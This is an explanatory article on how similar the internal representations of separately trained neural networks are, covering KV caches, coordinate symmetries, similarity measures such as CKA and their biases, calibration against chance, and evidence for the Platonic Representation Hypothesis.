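# Representational convergence between neural networks and the exchange of internal states

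## What an internal state is, and why two models cannot simply swap them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets through repeated small corrections. Representational convergence is the tendency of networks with no shared training history to arrange what they have learned in similar ways. Some researchers hold that large networks are converging on a single representation of the world. AI systems that work together mostly exchange text, but if two models arrange their knowledge alike, one might instead pass the other the numbers it has already computed. Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* that such an exchange could be richer and more efficient than text. They also warn against expecting the internal numbers of two differently trained models to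 be interchangeable, even for the same input text.

### One sentence through a transformer

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results on. The list a layer produces for a single input is its activation, and each position in that list is a unit, or coordinate. A layer's representation is the way its activations vary across many inputs, including which inputs produce similar activations.

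Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text piece by piece. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains this design with the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays", which a good model should continue with "basketball".

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list. We will suppose each of the three words is one token, though rarer words often break into several. For Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, the list has 151,669 entries, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that stands for the token. In Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion weights, each embedding has 2,560 numbers. At this point "Jordan" has the same vector whether the sentence is about the player or the country.

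The three vectors now pass through 36 layers, and each layer adds something to them. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Inside each layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately, and attention moves information between tokens.

In attention, the model multiplies each token's hidden state by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update "plays", it compares the query of "plays" with the keys of "Michael", "Jordan" and "plays" itself, multiplying each pair of vectors number by number and summing the products to get a score for each token. It converts the three scores into shares that add up to one and mixes the three values in those proportions. It then multiplies the result by another weight matrix and adds it to the hidden state of "plays". A token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Each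 layer runs several of these operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own weights.

In Beckmann and Butlin's simplified account, one head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The MLPs there combine the two names and add information about the person stored in the weights, including that he plays basketball. Another head then moves this information to the position of "plays". After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state of "plays" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "basketball" gets a high probability.

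To continue the sentence, the model will need the keys and values of all the earlier tokens again. Later text cannot change them, so the model stores the key and value vectors of every token at every layer in the KV cache. It fills the cache while processing the input, a phase called prefill, and adds to it with each token it generates. In Qwen3-4B, where groups of heads share keys and values, each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token. That makes 576 vectors per token over the 36 layers, by the figures in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) stresses that every number in these vectors is a function of the hidden state at the same layer. The cache is therefore a second form of the same material, arranged for use by attention.

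"Internal state" is a general term for activations, hidden states and KV caches. What a model stores for one word depends on the words before it. In "Michael Jordan plays", for example, the state for "plays" depends on "Michael Jordan". *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed how strong this dependence can be. The researchers gave models a history in which a later record replaced an earlier one, blocked access to the earlier record's own cache entries, and asked about the old facts. Qwen3-4B still answered 74% of 600 questions correctly. When they also recomputed the later entries with the old record hidden, accuracy fell to 32.7%, so the entries for later text had evidently held much of the information.

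### The coordinates are arbitrary

Suppose a very small network, A, has two inputs and two hidden units, without the bending function for now. Unit 1 adds the inputs, and unit 2 subtracts the second input from the first. The output is 1 times unit 1 plus 3 times unit 2. For the input (3, 1), the hidden activation is (4, 2) and the output is 4 + 6 = 10.

Network B is A with its two units swapped, each keeping its incoming and outgoing weights. For the same input, B's activation is (2, 4). Its outgoing weights are (3, 1), so its output is again 6 + 4 = 10. A and B give the same output for every input.

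Network C mixes the units. It multiplies A's activation by an invertible matrix R and multiplies the next layer's weights by the inverse of R, which exactly undoes the mixing. With R = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], the activation (4, 2) becomes (2·4 + 2, 4 + 2) = (10, 6). The inverse of R is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], which turns the outgoing weights (1, 3) into (−2, 5). The output is still −2·10 + 5·6 = 10.

| Network | Activation for input (3, 1) | Outgoing weights | Output | Output if given A's activation (4, 2) |
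|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | (1, 3) | 10 | 10 |
| B (units swapped) | (2, 4) | (3, 1) | 10 | 14 |
| C (units mixed by R) | (10, 6) | (−2, 5) | 10 | 2 |

The last column shows the attempted exchange, which fails. In B, the list (4, 2) is the activation for the input (3, −1), whose correct output is 14. C computes the same list for the input (1, 1), whose correct output is 2. The state C receives is therefore well-formed and causes no error, but it stands for a different input in C than in B.

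How much of this freedom a real network has depends on its parts. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), reports that purely linear layers allow any invertible R, as in network C. A bending function that acts on each unit separately rules out most mixtures but still allows swapping units, because shuffling the numbers before or after bending them gives the same result. Some functions allow a little more. With the hyperbolic tangent, for example, one can also flip the sign of a unit and of its outgoing weights.

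A transformer's hidden state can be expressed in many different coordinates without changing what the model computes, because the layers take numbers from it, and add numbers to it, through linear maps. Normalisation, a rescaling step before each component, limits the choice of coordinates. Many open models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its overall size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that in such a model one can reorder the coordinates of the hidden state and flip the sign of any of them, provided that the weights change to match. Coordinate 17 of one model may then be minus coordinate 203 of another that computes exactly the same thing. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers allows 2^4096 × 4,096! equivalent versions of one model.

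Sweeney checked the proof on real models. Random relabellings of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B-chat changed their output scores by at most 0.000128, which is rounding error. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the average, so independent sign flips should alter its output. When he made such flips in GPT-2 as a control, the scores changed by 105.8.

Folding the gains into the neighbouring weights makes rotations possible too, because rotating a vector does not change its length. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates the hidden states of trained models so that they run well with 4-bit numbers, and the outputs change only because of the lower precision.

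The keys in the KV cache can also vary without changing the model's output. Attention uses keys only by comparing them with queries, so multiplying the keys by one matrix and the queries by another that cancels it leaves every comparison unchanged. Zhao and colleagues describe this for the basic attention formula. Many current models also rotate queries and keys according to a token's position in the text, which restricts the choice of matrix but does not eliminate it. Two models with identical hidden states could therefore still have different numbers in their caches.

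None of these choices affects the output, so training does not favor one over another. Which unit does what depends on the random initial weights.

### Copies, relatives and separately trained models

How serious the problem is depends on how the two models are related.

Copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same coordinates. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *See What I See, Know What I Think* that copies can share caches directly, whereas different models generally need some alignment first. Companies that serve language models to many users already reuse caches within one model. The standard method, as *KVShareArena* (2026) describes it, requires the same model and identical text before the reused passage, for the reason Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows. A copy could also rebuild the cache by processing the same text itself, so sharing caches between copies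 mainly saves computation.

Relatives are models derived from the same parent. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on narrower material. *DroidSpeak* (2024), a system for sharing caches among such models, gives the example of a customer-support agent and a legal assistant made from the same foundation model. Successive versions of a product can also be relatives. GLM-5.3, for example, builds on the base model of GLM-5.2, according to *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026). Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and mostly leaves the coordinates where they were. Sweeney reports that 96.2% to 100% of them kept their places across several families of descendants. A relative's state is therefore in roughly the right format, and the open question is how far its contents have drifted.

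Two separately trained models start from different random weights, so nothing ties the coordinates of one to those of the other. They also compute somewhat different functions, so there may be no exact relabelling between them, although there was one for networks A, B and C. Dery and colleagues add that the discrepancies compound with depth, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it.

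The internal states of two models often differ even in shape. Qwen3-8B and IBM's Granite 3.0-8B both have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, but they differ in other dimensions. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists published configurations in which Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, while Granite has 40 layers and about 49,000 tokens. Because the layer counts differ, layer 20 of one model has no obvious counterpart in the other. Different tokenizers can also split the same sentence in different places, so that the tenth hidden state of one model covers a different stretch of text from the tenth of the other.

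Product names don't reliably indicate which models are related. Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 come from separate training runs, according to Sweeney, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which another company released, is related to Qwen2.5. Separately trained models are also not necessarily independent. The Qwen3 models of different sizes share a tokenizer and a training recipe, and Alibaba trained the smaller ones partly on the outputs of larger ones. A successful exchange between two of them would therefore be weaker evidence about models in general than one between models from different companies.

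Dery and colleagues arranged their experiments along this scale. They started with two checkpoints (saved stages) of one training run, then used a Russian and a Spanish specialist model derived from the same parent model, then three models that differed only in their random starting weights, and finally two models with 4 and 16 layers.

### The question and the order of work

The sender is the model that passes on its internal state, and the receiver is the model that takes it in. In text communication, the sender writes a message, and the receiver tokenizes it and computes its own states. This works for any two models that handle the same language, even if their internal coordinates differ. In latent communication, the sender transmits its states without converting them to text. Separately trained models need an adapter to do this, which is a trained module that converts the sender's states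 into a form the receiver can use. The question is whether such an exchange can replace text, or whether separately trained models still need a common language.

Networks with different coordinates may still be able to exchange activations through an adapter. A and C cannot use each other's activations directly, but multiplying any activation of C by the inverse of R gives A's activation for the same input exactly. For example, (10, 6) becomes (4, 2). If separately trained models differed only by a matrix like R, an adapter would be easy to fit and would lose nothing. But if they have organised their knowledge differently, no change of coordinates will make their activations match, and an adapter will have to translate between them, which may lose information.

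To tell these situations apart, we first have to measure how similar the representations are. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) sorts research on comparing representations by whether it aims to measure their similarity, bridge them into a shared space, or increase their similarity by changing one of the systems. An exchange between finished models needs the first two. To measure similarity, we must decide which differences to ignore. A's activations for the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 1) are about 2.8 apart, as are B's, but C's are 7.2 apart, so a score based on distances would rate A and B identical and C different.

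With a similarity measure, researchers can judge how much similarity to expect between large models, and whether there is a reason for it that would also hold for models nobody has compared yet. Next, they fit a map from one model's states to the other's and test it by running the receiver on the mapped states, because a map can match most of the numbers and still miss the few that affect the output. They can then decide which states to send and how to build the channel. Once the channel runs, they need to check that the receiver's answers depend on what the message contains, because a receiver that also has the question may answer well without the message. A comparison with plain text is worth making only after that check.

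## Measuring how similar two models' representations are

To compare two models, a researcher gives both the same inputs and records the activations at one layer of each. This produces two matrices, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate of the activations. A given row must come from the same input in both matrices, but the columns don't have to correspond, and X may have more of them than Y. The researcher then centres both matrices by subtracting each column's average from every number in it, so that a constant offset between the models has no effect. Finally, the researcher chooses a similarity measure and applies it to X and Y.

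Two language models' tokenizers may split the same text in different places, so if each row represents a token, the rows may not match between models. One solution is to average the hidden states of all the tokens in a text to get one row per text, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić did in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). But averaging discards the differences between tokens, which a receiver might need.

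### The measures

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than thirty measures of representational similarity and compares them partly by their invariances, the changes to a representation that leave the score unchanged. Most work on convergence uses the same few measures.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each model, it measures how dissimilar every pair of inputs is, for example by the distance between their activations. It then correlates the two models' lists of dissimilarities, usually with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the numbers. RSA does not require matching the columns of the two models, because each dissimilarity is computed within a single model.

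Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as the narrower matrix has columns. The score is the average of the pairs' correlations. Before applying CCA, singular vector CCA (SVCCA) reduces each matrix to its top principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, keeping just enough to account for, say, 99% of the variance.

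*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks. Linear CKA takes the dot product of each column of X with each column of Y, squares these dot products, adds them up, and divides by a term that makes a representation's score with itself equal to 1. Comparing the dot products between inputs in one model with those in the other gives the same number. CKA is therefore close to RSA, but uses dot products instead of distances.

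Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two sets of points after one is rotated or reflected to lie as close as possible to the other. The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses less information than the measures above. It is the fraction of each input's k nearest neighbours that the two models share, averaged over all inputs. Linear regression measures similarity as the share of Y's variance that a linear map from X can predict.

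In the table, ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M, ‖M‖∗ is the sum of its singular values (the factors by which M stretches space along its main axes), and Mᵀ is M with rows and columns exchanged. Reordering the units counts as a rotation or reflection.

| Measure | Formula, for centred X and Y | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Spearman correlation of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) with d(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs of inputs | Depends on d. With Euclidean distance: rotation, reflection, shift, overall scale |
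| Mean CCA | (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p, where ρᵢ is the i-th canonical correlation and p the smaller number of columns | Any invertible linear map, shift |
| SVCCA | Mean CCA of the leading principal components | Rotation, reflection, shift, overall scale |
| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖) | Rotation, reflection, shift, overall scale |
| Procrustes distance | minimum of ‖XQ − Y‖ over rotations and reflections Q, which equals √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗) | Rotation, reflection, and shift through the centring |
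| Mutual nearest-neighbour score | average over inputs of (shared neighbours among the k nearest) / k | Anything that leaves each input's k nearest neighbours the same |
| Linear regression R² | 1 − (minimum of ‖Y − XB‖² over matrices B) / ‖Y‖² | Any invertible linear map of X; rotation and overall scale of Y |

A nonlinear version of CKA replaces the dot product of two activations with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−distance²/2σ²). A small σ makes the score depend mostly on inputs whose activations are very close together.

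### Four points by hand

Suppose a layer has two units and we feed in four inputs. The first model's activations are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so X is already centred. The second model's activations are the same points rotated by 90 degrees: (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

We compute CKA from XᵀX, YᵀY and YᵀX. XᵀX is [[2, 0], [0, 2]], and its squared entries sum to 8, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √8. YᵀY, computed from the rotated points, is the same matrix, so ‖YᵀY‖ = √8 too. YᵀX is [[0, −2], [2, 0]], and its squared entries also sum to 8, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 8. CKA is therefore 8 / (√8 · √8) = 1.

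A third model stretches the second axis threefold, giving (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). YᵀX is [[2, 0], [0, 6]], whose squared entries sum to 40, and YᵀY is [[2, 0], [0, 18]], whose squared entries sum to 328. CKA falls to 40 / (√8 · √328), or about 0.78. Canonical correlation stays at 1 because the first column is unchanged and the second is three times the original.

| Measure | Rotated | One axis stretched threefold | Everything doubled |
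|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Mean CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0 | 2.83 | 2 |
| RSA with Euclidean distance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| RSA with cosine similarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

RSA gives the stretched points a score of 0 or 1, depending on the dissimilarity measure. In the original square, opposite points are 2 apart and all other pairs are about 1.4 apart. After the stretch, one opposite pair is the closest (still 2 apart), the other is the farthest (6), and the remaining pairs are about 3.2 apart. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances is zero. With cosines the score is 1, because the stretch doesn't change the direction of any of the four points from the centre. An RSA score is therefore hard to interpret if the paper doesn't name the dissimilarity measure.

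The square can't illustrate the nearest-neighbour score, because each point has two equally near neighbours. Instead, suppose one model places six words along a line: cat at 0, dog at 1, car at 10, bus at 11, red at 20 and blue at 21. Another model swaps the first two pairs, putting car and bus at 0 and 1, and cat and dog at 10 and 11. With k = 1, every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the score is 1. Linear CKA is only 0.25, because the pairs have moved relative to one another.

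### Which differences should a measure ignore?

When models exchange internal states, the measure should ignore only the differences that the receiver, or an adapter between the sender and receiver, could undo, because any other difference would remain when the state arrived. A receiver with no adapter can undo nothing, so even the quarter turn would spoil the message, although almost every measure in the table gives it a perfect score. An adapter that can rotate will fix the quarter turn, and one that can apply any linear map will also fix the stretch, by dividing the second coordinate by three. No linear adapter can swap cat and dog with car and bus while leaving red and blue in place.

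By that rule, CCA or linear regression looks like the right choice for a linear adapter, but both can give a high score even when the adapter would amplify noise. If the sender's second coordinate were a thousandth of its usual size, CCA would still give a perfect score, but the adapter would have to multiply that coordinate by a thousand, along with any noise or rounding error in it. Kornblith and colleagues object to CCA for a related reason. They point out that networks trained from different starting weights tend to agree on which directions are large, and that gradient descent learns along large directions first. CCA ignores the size of each direction, so it gives the same score to two networks that agree only on their largest directions and to two that agree only on their smallest.

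One test of these measures used ten image networks with the same ten-layer design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the test checked whether the most similar layer of another network was the one at the same depth. With linear CKA it was 99.3% of the time, with linear regression 45.4%, and with SVCCA 9.9%. Mean CCA did worse than guessing, at 1.4%.

This result was a major reason CKA became the standard measure, but it is weaker evidence for using CKA on language models. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers, whose layers all have equal width, every measure did reasonably well, and one version of CCA was among the best. Finding the matching layer is also much easier than making its contents usable, so a measure could pass this test every time and still ignore differences that matter to the receiving model.

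### Too few inputs for the number of dimensions

Models have wide layers, and researchers often compare them on a thousand inputs or so. This causes trouble for nearly every measure above.

CCA ignores all invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this property gives the same score to every representation with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, provided no input's activation is a weighted sum of the others. This happens because an invertible linear map can turn any such representation into any other. The hidden states of Qwen3-4B have 2,560 dimensions, so a CCA comparison on 2,000 texts would be meaningless. Linear regression has the same weakness when it is scored on the inputs used to fit it, because with enough dimensions it can predict anything, including noise.

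CKA doesn't break down so completely, but it drifts upwards. Suppose two models are unrelated and their activations are random numbers with variance 1. Any one coordinate of X will still have a small chance covariance with any one coordinate of Y. Gröger and colleagues show that its expected square is 1/(n − 1) for n inputs. There are as many of these covariances as there are pairs of coordinates, and linear CKA adds up all their squares. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the resulting chance value. When both models have width p, it simplifies to

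p / (p + n + 1).

For two unrelated models of width 4,096, the formula gives a CKA of 0.80 on 1,024 inputs, 0.29 on 10,000 and 0.04 on 100,000. So a reported CKA of 0.8 might reflect a close match or only chance, and a reader can't tell which without knowing the width and the number of inputs. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions than the width, so the formula only roughly estimates the CKA they would produce by chance.

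Inflation also affects models that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues consider two representations built from a shared signal plus independent noise, whose true CKA is below 1. As the representations get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 whatever the true value. This happens because random activations in a very wide space are nearly at right angles to one another. The table of dot products between inputs therefore has large numbers on its diagonal, where each input is paired with itself, and comparatively small ones elsewhere. Any two tables with this pattern are similar, whatever the inputs were.

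The remedy specific to CKA is to leave the diagonal out. Let K and L be the two tables of dot products with zeros on the diagonal, K∘L their entry-by-entry product, KL their matrix product, and S(M) the sum of all entries of a matrix M. Debiased CKA replaces the numerator of CKA with

[S(K∘L) + S(K)·S(L)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·S(KL)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

and makes the same replacement in the two terms of the denominator. The result can be slightly negative for unrelated models.

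Murphy and colleagues show how much debiasing matters on real data. They compared two image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brains as they looked at the same pictures, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct order than for the shuffled one with functional MRI, and the same for both with magnetoencephalography. Without the shuffled comparison, the original scores could have been mistaken for evidence that the networks resembled the brain. Debiased CKA gave zero for the shuffled recordings and a small positive value for the correctly ordered MRI data.

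The nearest-neighbour score is much less affected. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), whatever the width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01. RSA also stayed near zero on random data in experiments by Gröger and colleagues.

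### Large directions and odd inputs

Linear CKA gives the most weight to high-variance components, even when it is computed on many inputs. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite it as a sum over pairs of principal components, one from each model, with each pair weighted by the product of their variances. If one component has ten times the standard deviation of another in both models, its variance is a hundred times larger in each, so agreement on it counts ten thousand times as much.

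CKA can therefore be high even when two networks share only a few directions. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained to sort pictures into ten classes shared about ten dimensions in their next-to-last layer, which has 64 units. These were roughly the dimensions the task required, and CKA was largely insensitive to the rest.

CKA can be close to 1 even when two models disagree about which items are nearest to each other. Suppose one model places three animals at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and three vehicles at 100, 101 and 103. Another model keeps the groups in place but swaps the second and third members of each, so the animals are at 0, 3 and 1. CKA is 0.999, but the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 is 0 because every item has a different nearest neighbour in the two models. The models agree almost perfectly for a message that only has to distinguish animals from vehicles, but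 not for one that has to identify a particular animal.

One outlying input can have the same effect. Suppose the first model gives four inputs the values 1, −1, 1, −1 and the second gives them 1, 1, −1, −1. The correlation is zero and so is CKA. If we add a fifth input to which both models give the value 100, CKA rises to 0.999, although the values for the other four inputs are still uncorrelated. An attacker can exploit this sensitivity. Murphy and colleagues cite work in which Davari and others raised or lowered CKA by shifting part of the data within a representation, without changing what the network did.

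### Searching through the layers

Researchers usually don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For Qwen3-8B and Granite 3.0-8B, which have 36 and 40 layers, that makes 1,440 pairs. If each pair had a 5% chance of passing some threshold by luck, we would expect 72 to pass even if no layers were really similar.

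The best chance score tends to rise with the number of pairs of layers searched. Gröger and colleagues prove that for M pairs its expected value is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where μ is the average chance score, σ describes how widely chance scores vary, and C is a constant. They also built pairs of fake models from random numbers, with 2 to 128 layers each, and found that the highest CKA rose with the number of layers. Larger models are generally both wider and deeper, and both properties raise their raw scores regardless of what the models have learned.

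### Calibrating a score against chance

Debiased CKA corrects one problem in one measure, but Gröger and colleagues propose null calibration, which works for any measure and also accounts for the search through layers. It extends the shuffling test that Murphy and colleagues used. Shuffling the rows of Y breaks the link between the models' responses to the same input, but leaves each model's width, depth and spread of activations intact. Any remaining score must come from those features and chance.

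1. Decide exactly which number to report, for instance the highest CKA over all pairs of layers, and compute it for the correctly matched data. Call it s.
2. Choose a significance level α, such as 0.05, and a number of shuffles K. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
3. Shuffle the rows of the second model's matrices, using the same new order for all of its layers, and compute the whole number again. If s is a maximum over 1,440 pairs, this step also takes the maximum over 1,440 pairs.
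4. Repeat step 3 until there are K shuffled scores, with a fresh order each time.
5. Put s and the shuffled scores in one list, from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. For α = 0.05 and K = 200, that is the 191st of 201.
6. The calibrated score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is not above τ. For a measure whose highest value is not 1, that value takes the place of the 1 in the denominator.
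7. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, add one, and divide by K + 1. This is the p-value, which says how unusual s would be if the models were unrelated.

Suppose two models of width 4,096 have a CKA of 0.85 on 1,024 inputs, and the threshold is 0.80. The calibrated score is (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25. With a threshold of 0.10, the same raw score would calibrate to 0.83. Identical representations normally keep a score of 1.

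The order in step 3 matters: the maximum must be taken after the shuffle. When Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each pair of layers in the fake models separately and then took the highest result, it still rose with depth. Calibrating the maximum itself removed the effect. On random data of many widths and sample sizes, the full procedure gave false positives in no more than about 5% of cases, as it should, and its results for CKA closely matched those of the debiased formula. The procedure is also fast. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on a single older graphics card.

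The shuffle assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. This assumption fails if the rows are successive tokens from a few documents, because tokens from the same document resemble each other in both models. In such cases, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling within groups or shuffling whole groups.

Calibration cannot restore information that a measure discards. When the width exceeds the number of inputs, CCA gives the same score for every shuffle, so calibration cannot distinguish the true pairing from a shuffled one. Calibration also doesn't remove the effect of the odd input at 100. In a set of a thousand inputs, where the two models' values for the other 999 are 1 or −1 and uncorrelated, that one input would still give a CKA of about 0.83. A shuffle would almost never pair it with itself, so the threshold would stay low and nearly all of the score would remain after calibration.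 The models do agree on that input, but measuring their similarity on the other 999 requires examining those inputs separately or comparing CKA with a neighbour score.

The calibrated score also has no natural scale, so a score of 0.25 does not mean that the models share a quarter of what they know. Calibration is most useful for comparing scores across models of different sizes, which is why Gröger and colleagues applied it to the evidence for convergence. After calibration, the upward trend in CKA largely disappeared, but the trend in neighbour scores did not.

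### Similar states and usable states

None of these scores shows that one model can compute with the other's states. The quarter turn has a CKA of 1, and calibration doesn't lower a perfect score when there are enough inputs. Yet a receiver would misread the turned states, just as networks B and C misread A's. A perfect CKA means that a suitable rotation exists for these inputs, but we still have to find it. A CKA of 0.9 doesn't even show whether the missing part is noise or the one direction on which the receiver's answer depends. To find out, we have to run the receiver on the converted states, as in model stitching.

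Klabunde and colleagues distinguish representational similarity from functional similarity, which compares the models' outputs. They argue that we shouldn't generally expect the two to correlate. Two models can give the same answers with quite different representations. If their answers differ substantially, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the whole difference. But a particular similarity measure may not detect the difference in representations that affects the answers.

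*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) found both kinds of mismatch. The researchers trained thousands of small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward between steps. In one task, a network had to remember the last signal, either +1 or −1, on each of three channels, which made eight possible combinations. SVCCA grouped the networks by design, which suggested that different designs had learned different things. But when the researchers examined how the states changed over time, they found that the networks solved the task in much the same way, with a stable resting state for each of the eight combinations and similar routes between them.

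They also found cases in which a trained network was closer to an untrained network of the same design, which could not do the task at all, than to a trained network of another design. These networks had 64 to 256 units and were tested on simple tasks, so large language models may behave differently. Still, in any comparison across designs, a similarity score can reflect how the networks were built more than what they can do.

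## Judging whether large models are converging

An engineer who wants to connect two models needs to know how similar they are. To decide whether such connections are worth developing, it also helps to know whether models become more similar as they improve, because an adapter that barely works today might then work well with the next generation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that, as models improve, networks with different training objectives, different data and even different kinds of data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality".

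The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. Images and texts are the shadows here, and the hypothesis is that a good enough model of either will recover the world that casts them. This is a stronger claim than that all good networks end up alike, since networks could also become alike by sharing the same errors. Exchanging internal states requires only that the networks be alike, so two models with the same mistaken picture of the world could still use each other's states. Huh and colleagues conclude that if two representations are aligned, a simple function should be enough to convert one into the other.

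### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places from the Places-365 dataset. They counted how many of the 19 tasks in a separate image-classification benchmark each model solved, where solving a task meant reaching at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They grouped the models by this count and averaged the mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, with k = 10. The groups that solved more tasks had higher scores.

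But the groups differed in more than ability. Sixty-one of the 78 models were ResNets, an older network design, and nearly all of those were trained on one of several dozen image datasets, many of them synthetic. The weak groups may therefore have contained networks trained on images with little in common, which could make their representations differ regardless of ability.

The better-known experiment compares models trained on different kinds of data. The researchers gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions, then checked whether images that were neighbours in a vision model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models included DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. The researchers averaged each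 caption's hidden states over its tokens, clipped unusually large values, scaled every vector to the same length, and took the highest neighbour score over all pairs of layers.

Language models that predicted web text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP scored higher than the other vision models, as expected from its training on captions, but lost some of that lead after fine-tuning on image classification. Language models that shared more neighbours with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

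The highest score was 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, meaning that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a large difference still to explain.

Some of the gap arises because a short caption omits most of what a picture shows, and a picture can't show some things that text can express, such as a belief in free speech. The researchers had a language model summarise long image descriptions at several lengths, and the longer summaries aligned better with the images. They suggest that two models can align only as far as their inputs carry the same information. Two language models reading the same text don't face this limit, so the scores between vision and language probably understate the alignment available for an exchange between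 language models.

The evidence for convergence depended on the similarity measure from the start. With CKA, Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak upward trend, even between models of the same kind. They chose the neighbour score partly because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important. They also tried a version of CKA that counts only near neighbours, and the trend became clearer as they counted fewer. Their evidence was thus mostly about which items lie close together, although the hypothesis is about whole representations.

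### Retests with calibration and with larger pools

When Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models with their calibration, the neighbour score still trended upward, but the upward trend in CKA largely disappeared. They also found that the distances to neighbours did not match across models. They therefore propose a narrower hypothesis, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which states that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. It is named after Plato's student Aristotle, whose *Categories* deals with relations between things.

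For an adapter, this is much weaker than the original claim, because the adapter has to produce a particular vector. Lists of neighbours only loosely determine where a vector lies, as the earlier example of six words on a line showed.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the neighbour score in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the pool from which neighbours are drawn. They suspected that 1,024 examples were too few. In a small pool, a picture of a car may have only one other car as a candidate neighbour, so both models pick it because nothing else is closer. With many cars available, a vision model might reasonably pick one in the same pose and a language model a caption about the same make, so their choices wouldn't match.

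The researchers kept the original 1,024 image-caption pairs as queries and searched for their neighbours in pools of up to 15 million pairs, after removing near-duplicates. They mainly used the vision model DINOv2 and a version of the language model OpenLLaMA with three billion weights. Agreement between the two models fell steeply as the pool grew, even though both models found closer neighbours. Going from 1,024 to a million examples raised the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour from 0.80 to 0.91 in the vision model and from 0.50 to 0.76 in the language model.

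| Neighbours counted | Score with 1,024 examples | Score with 15 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

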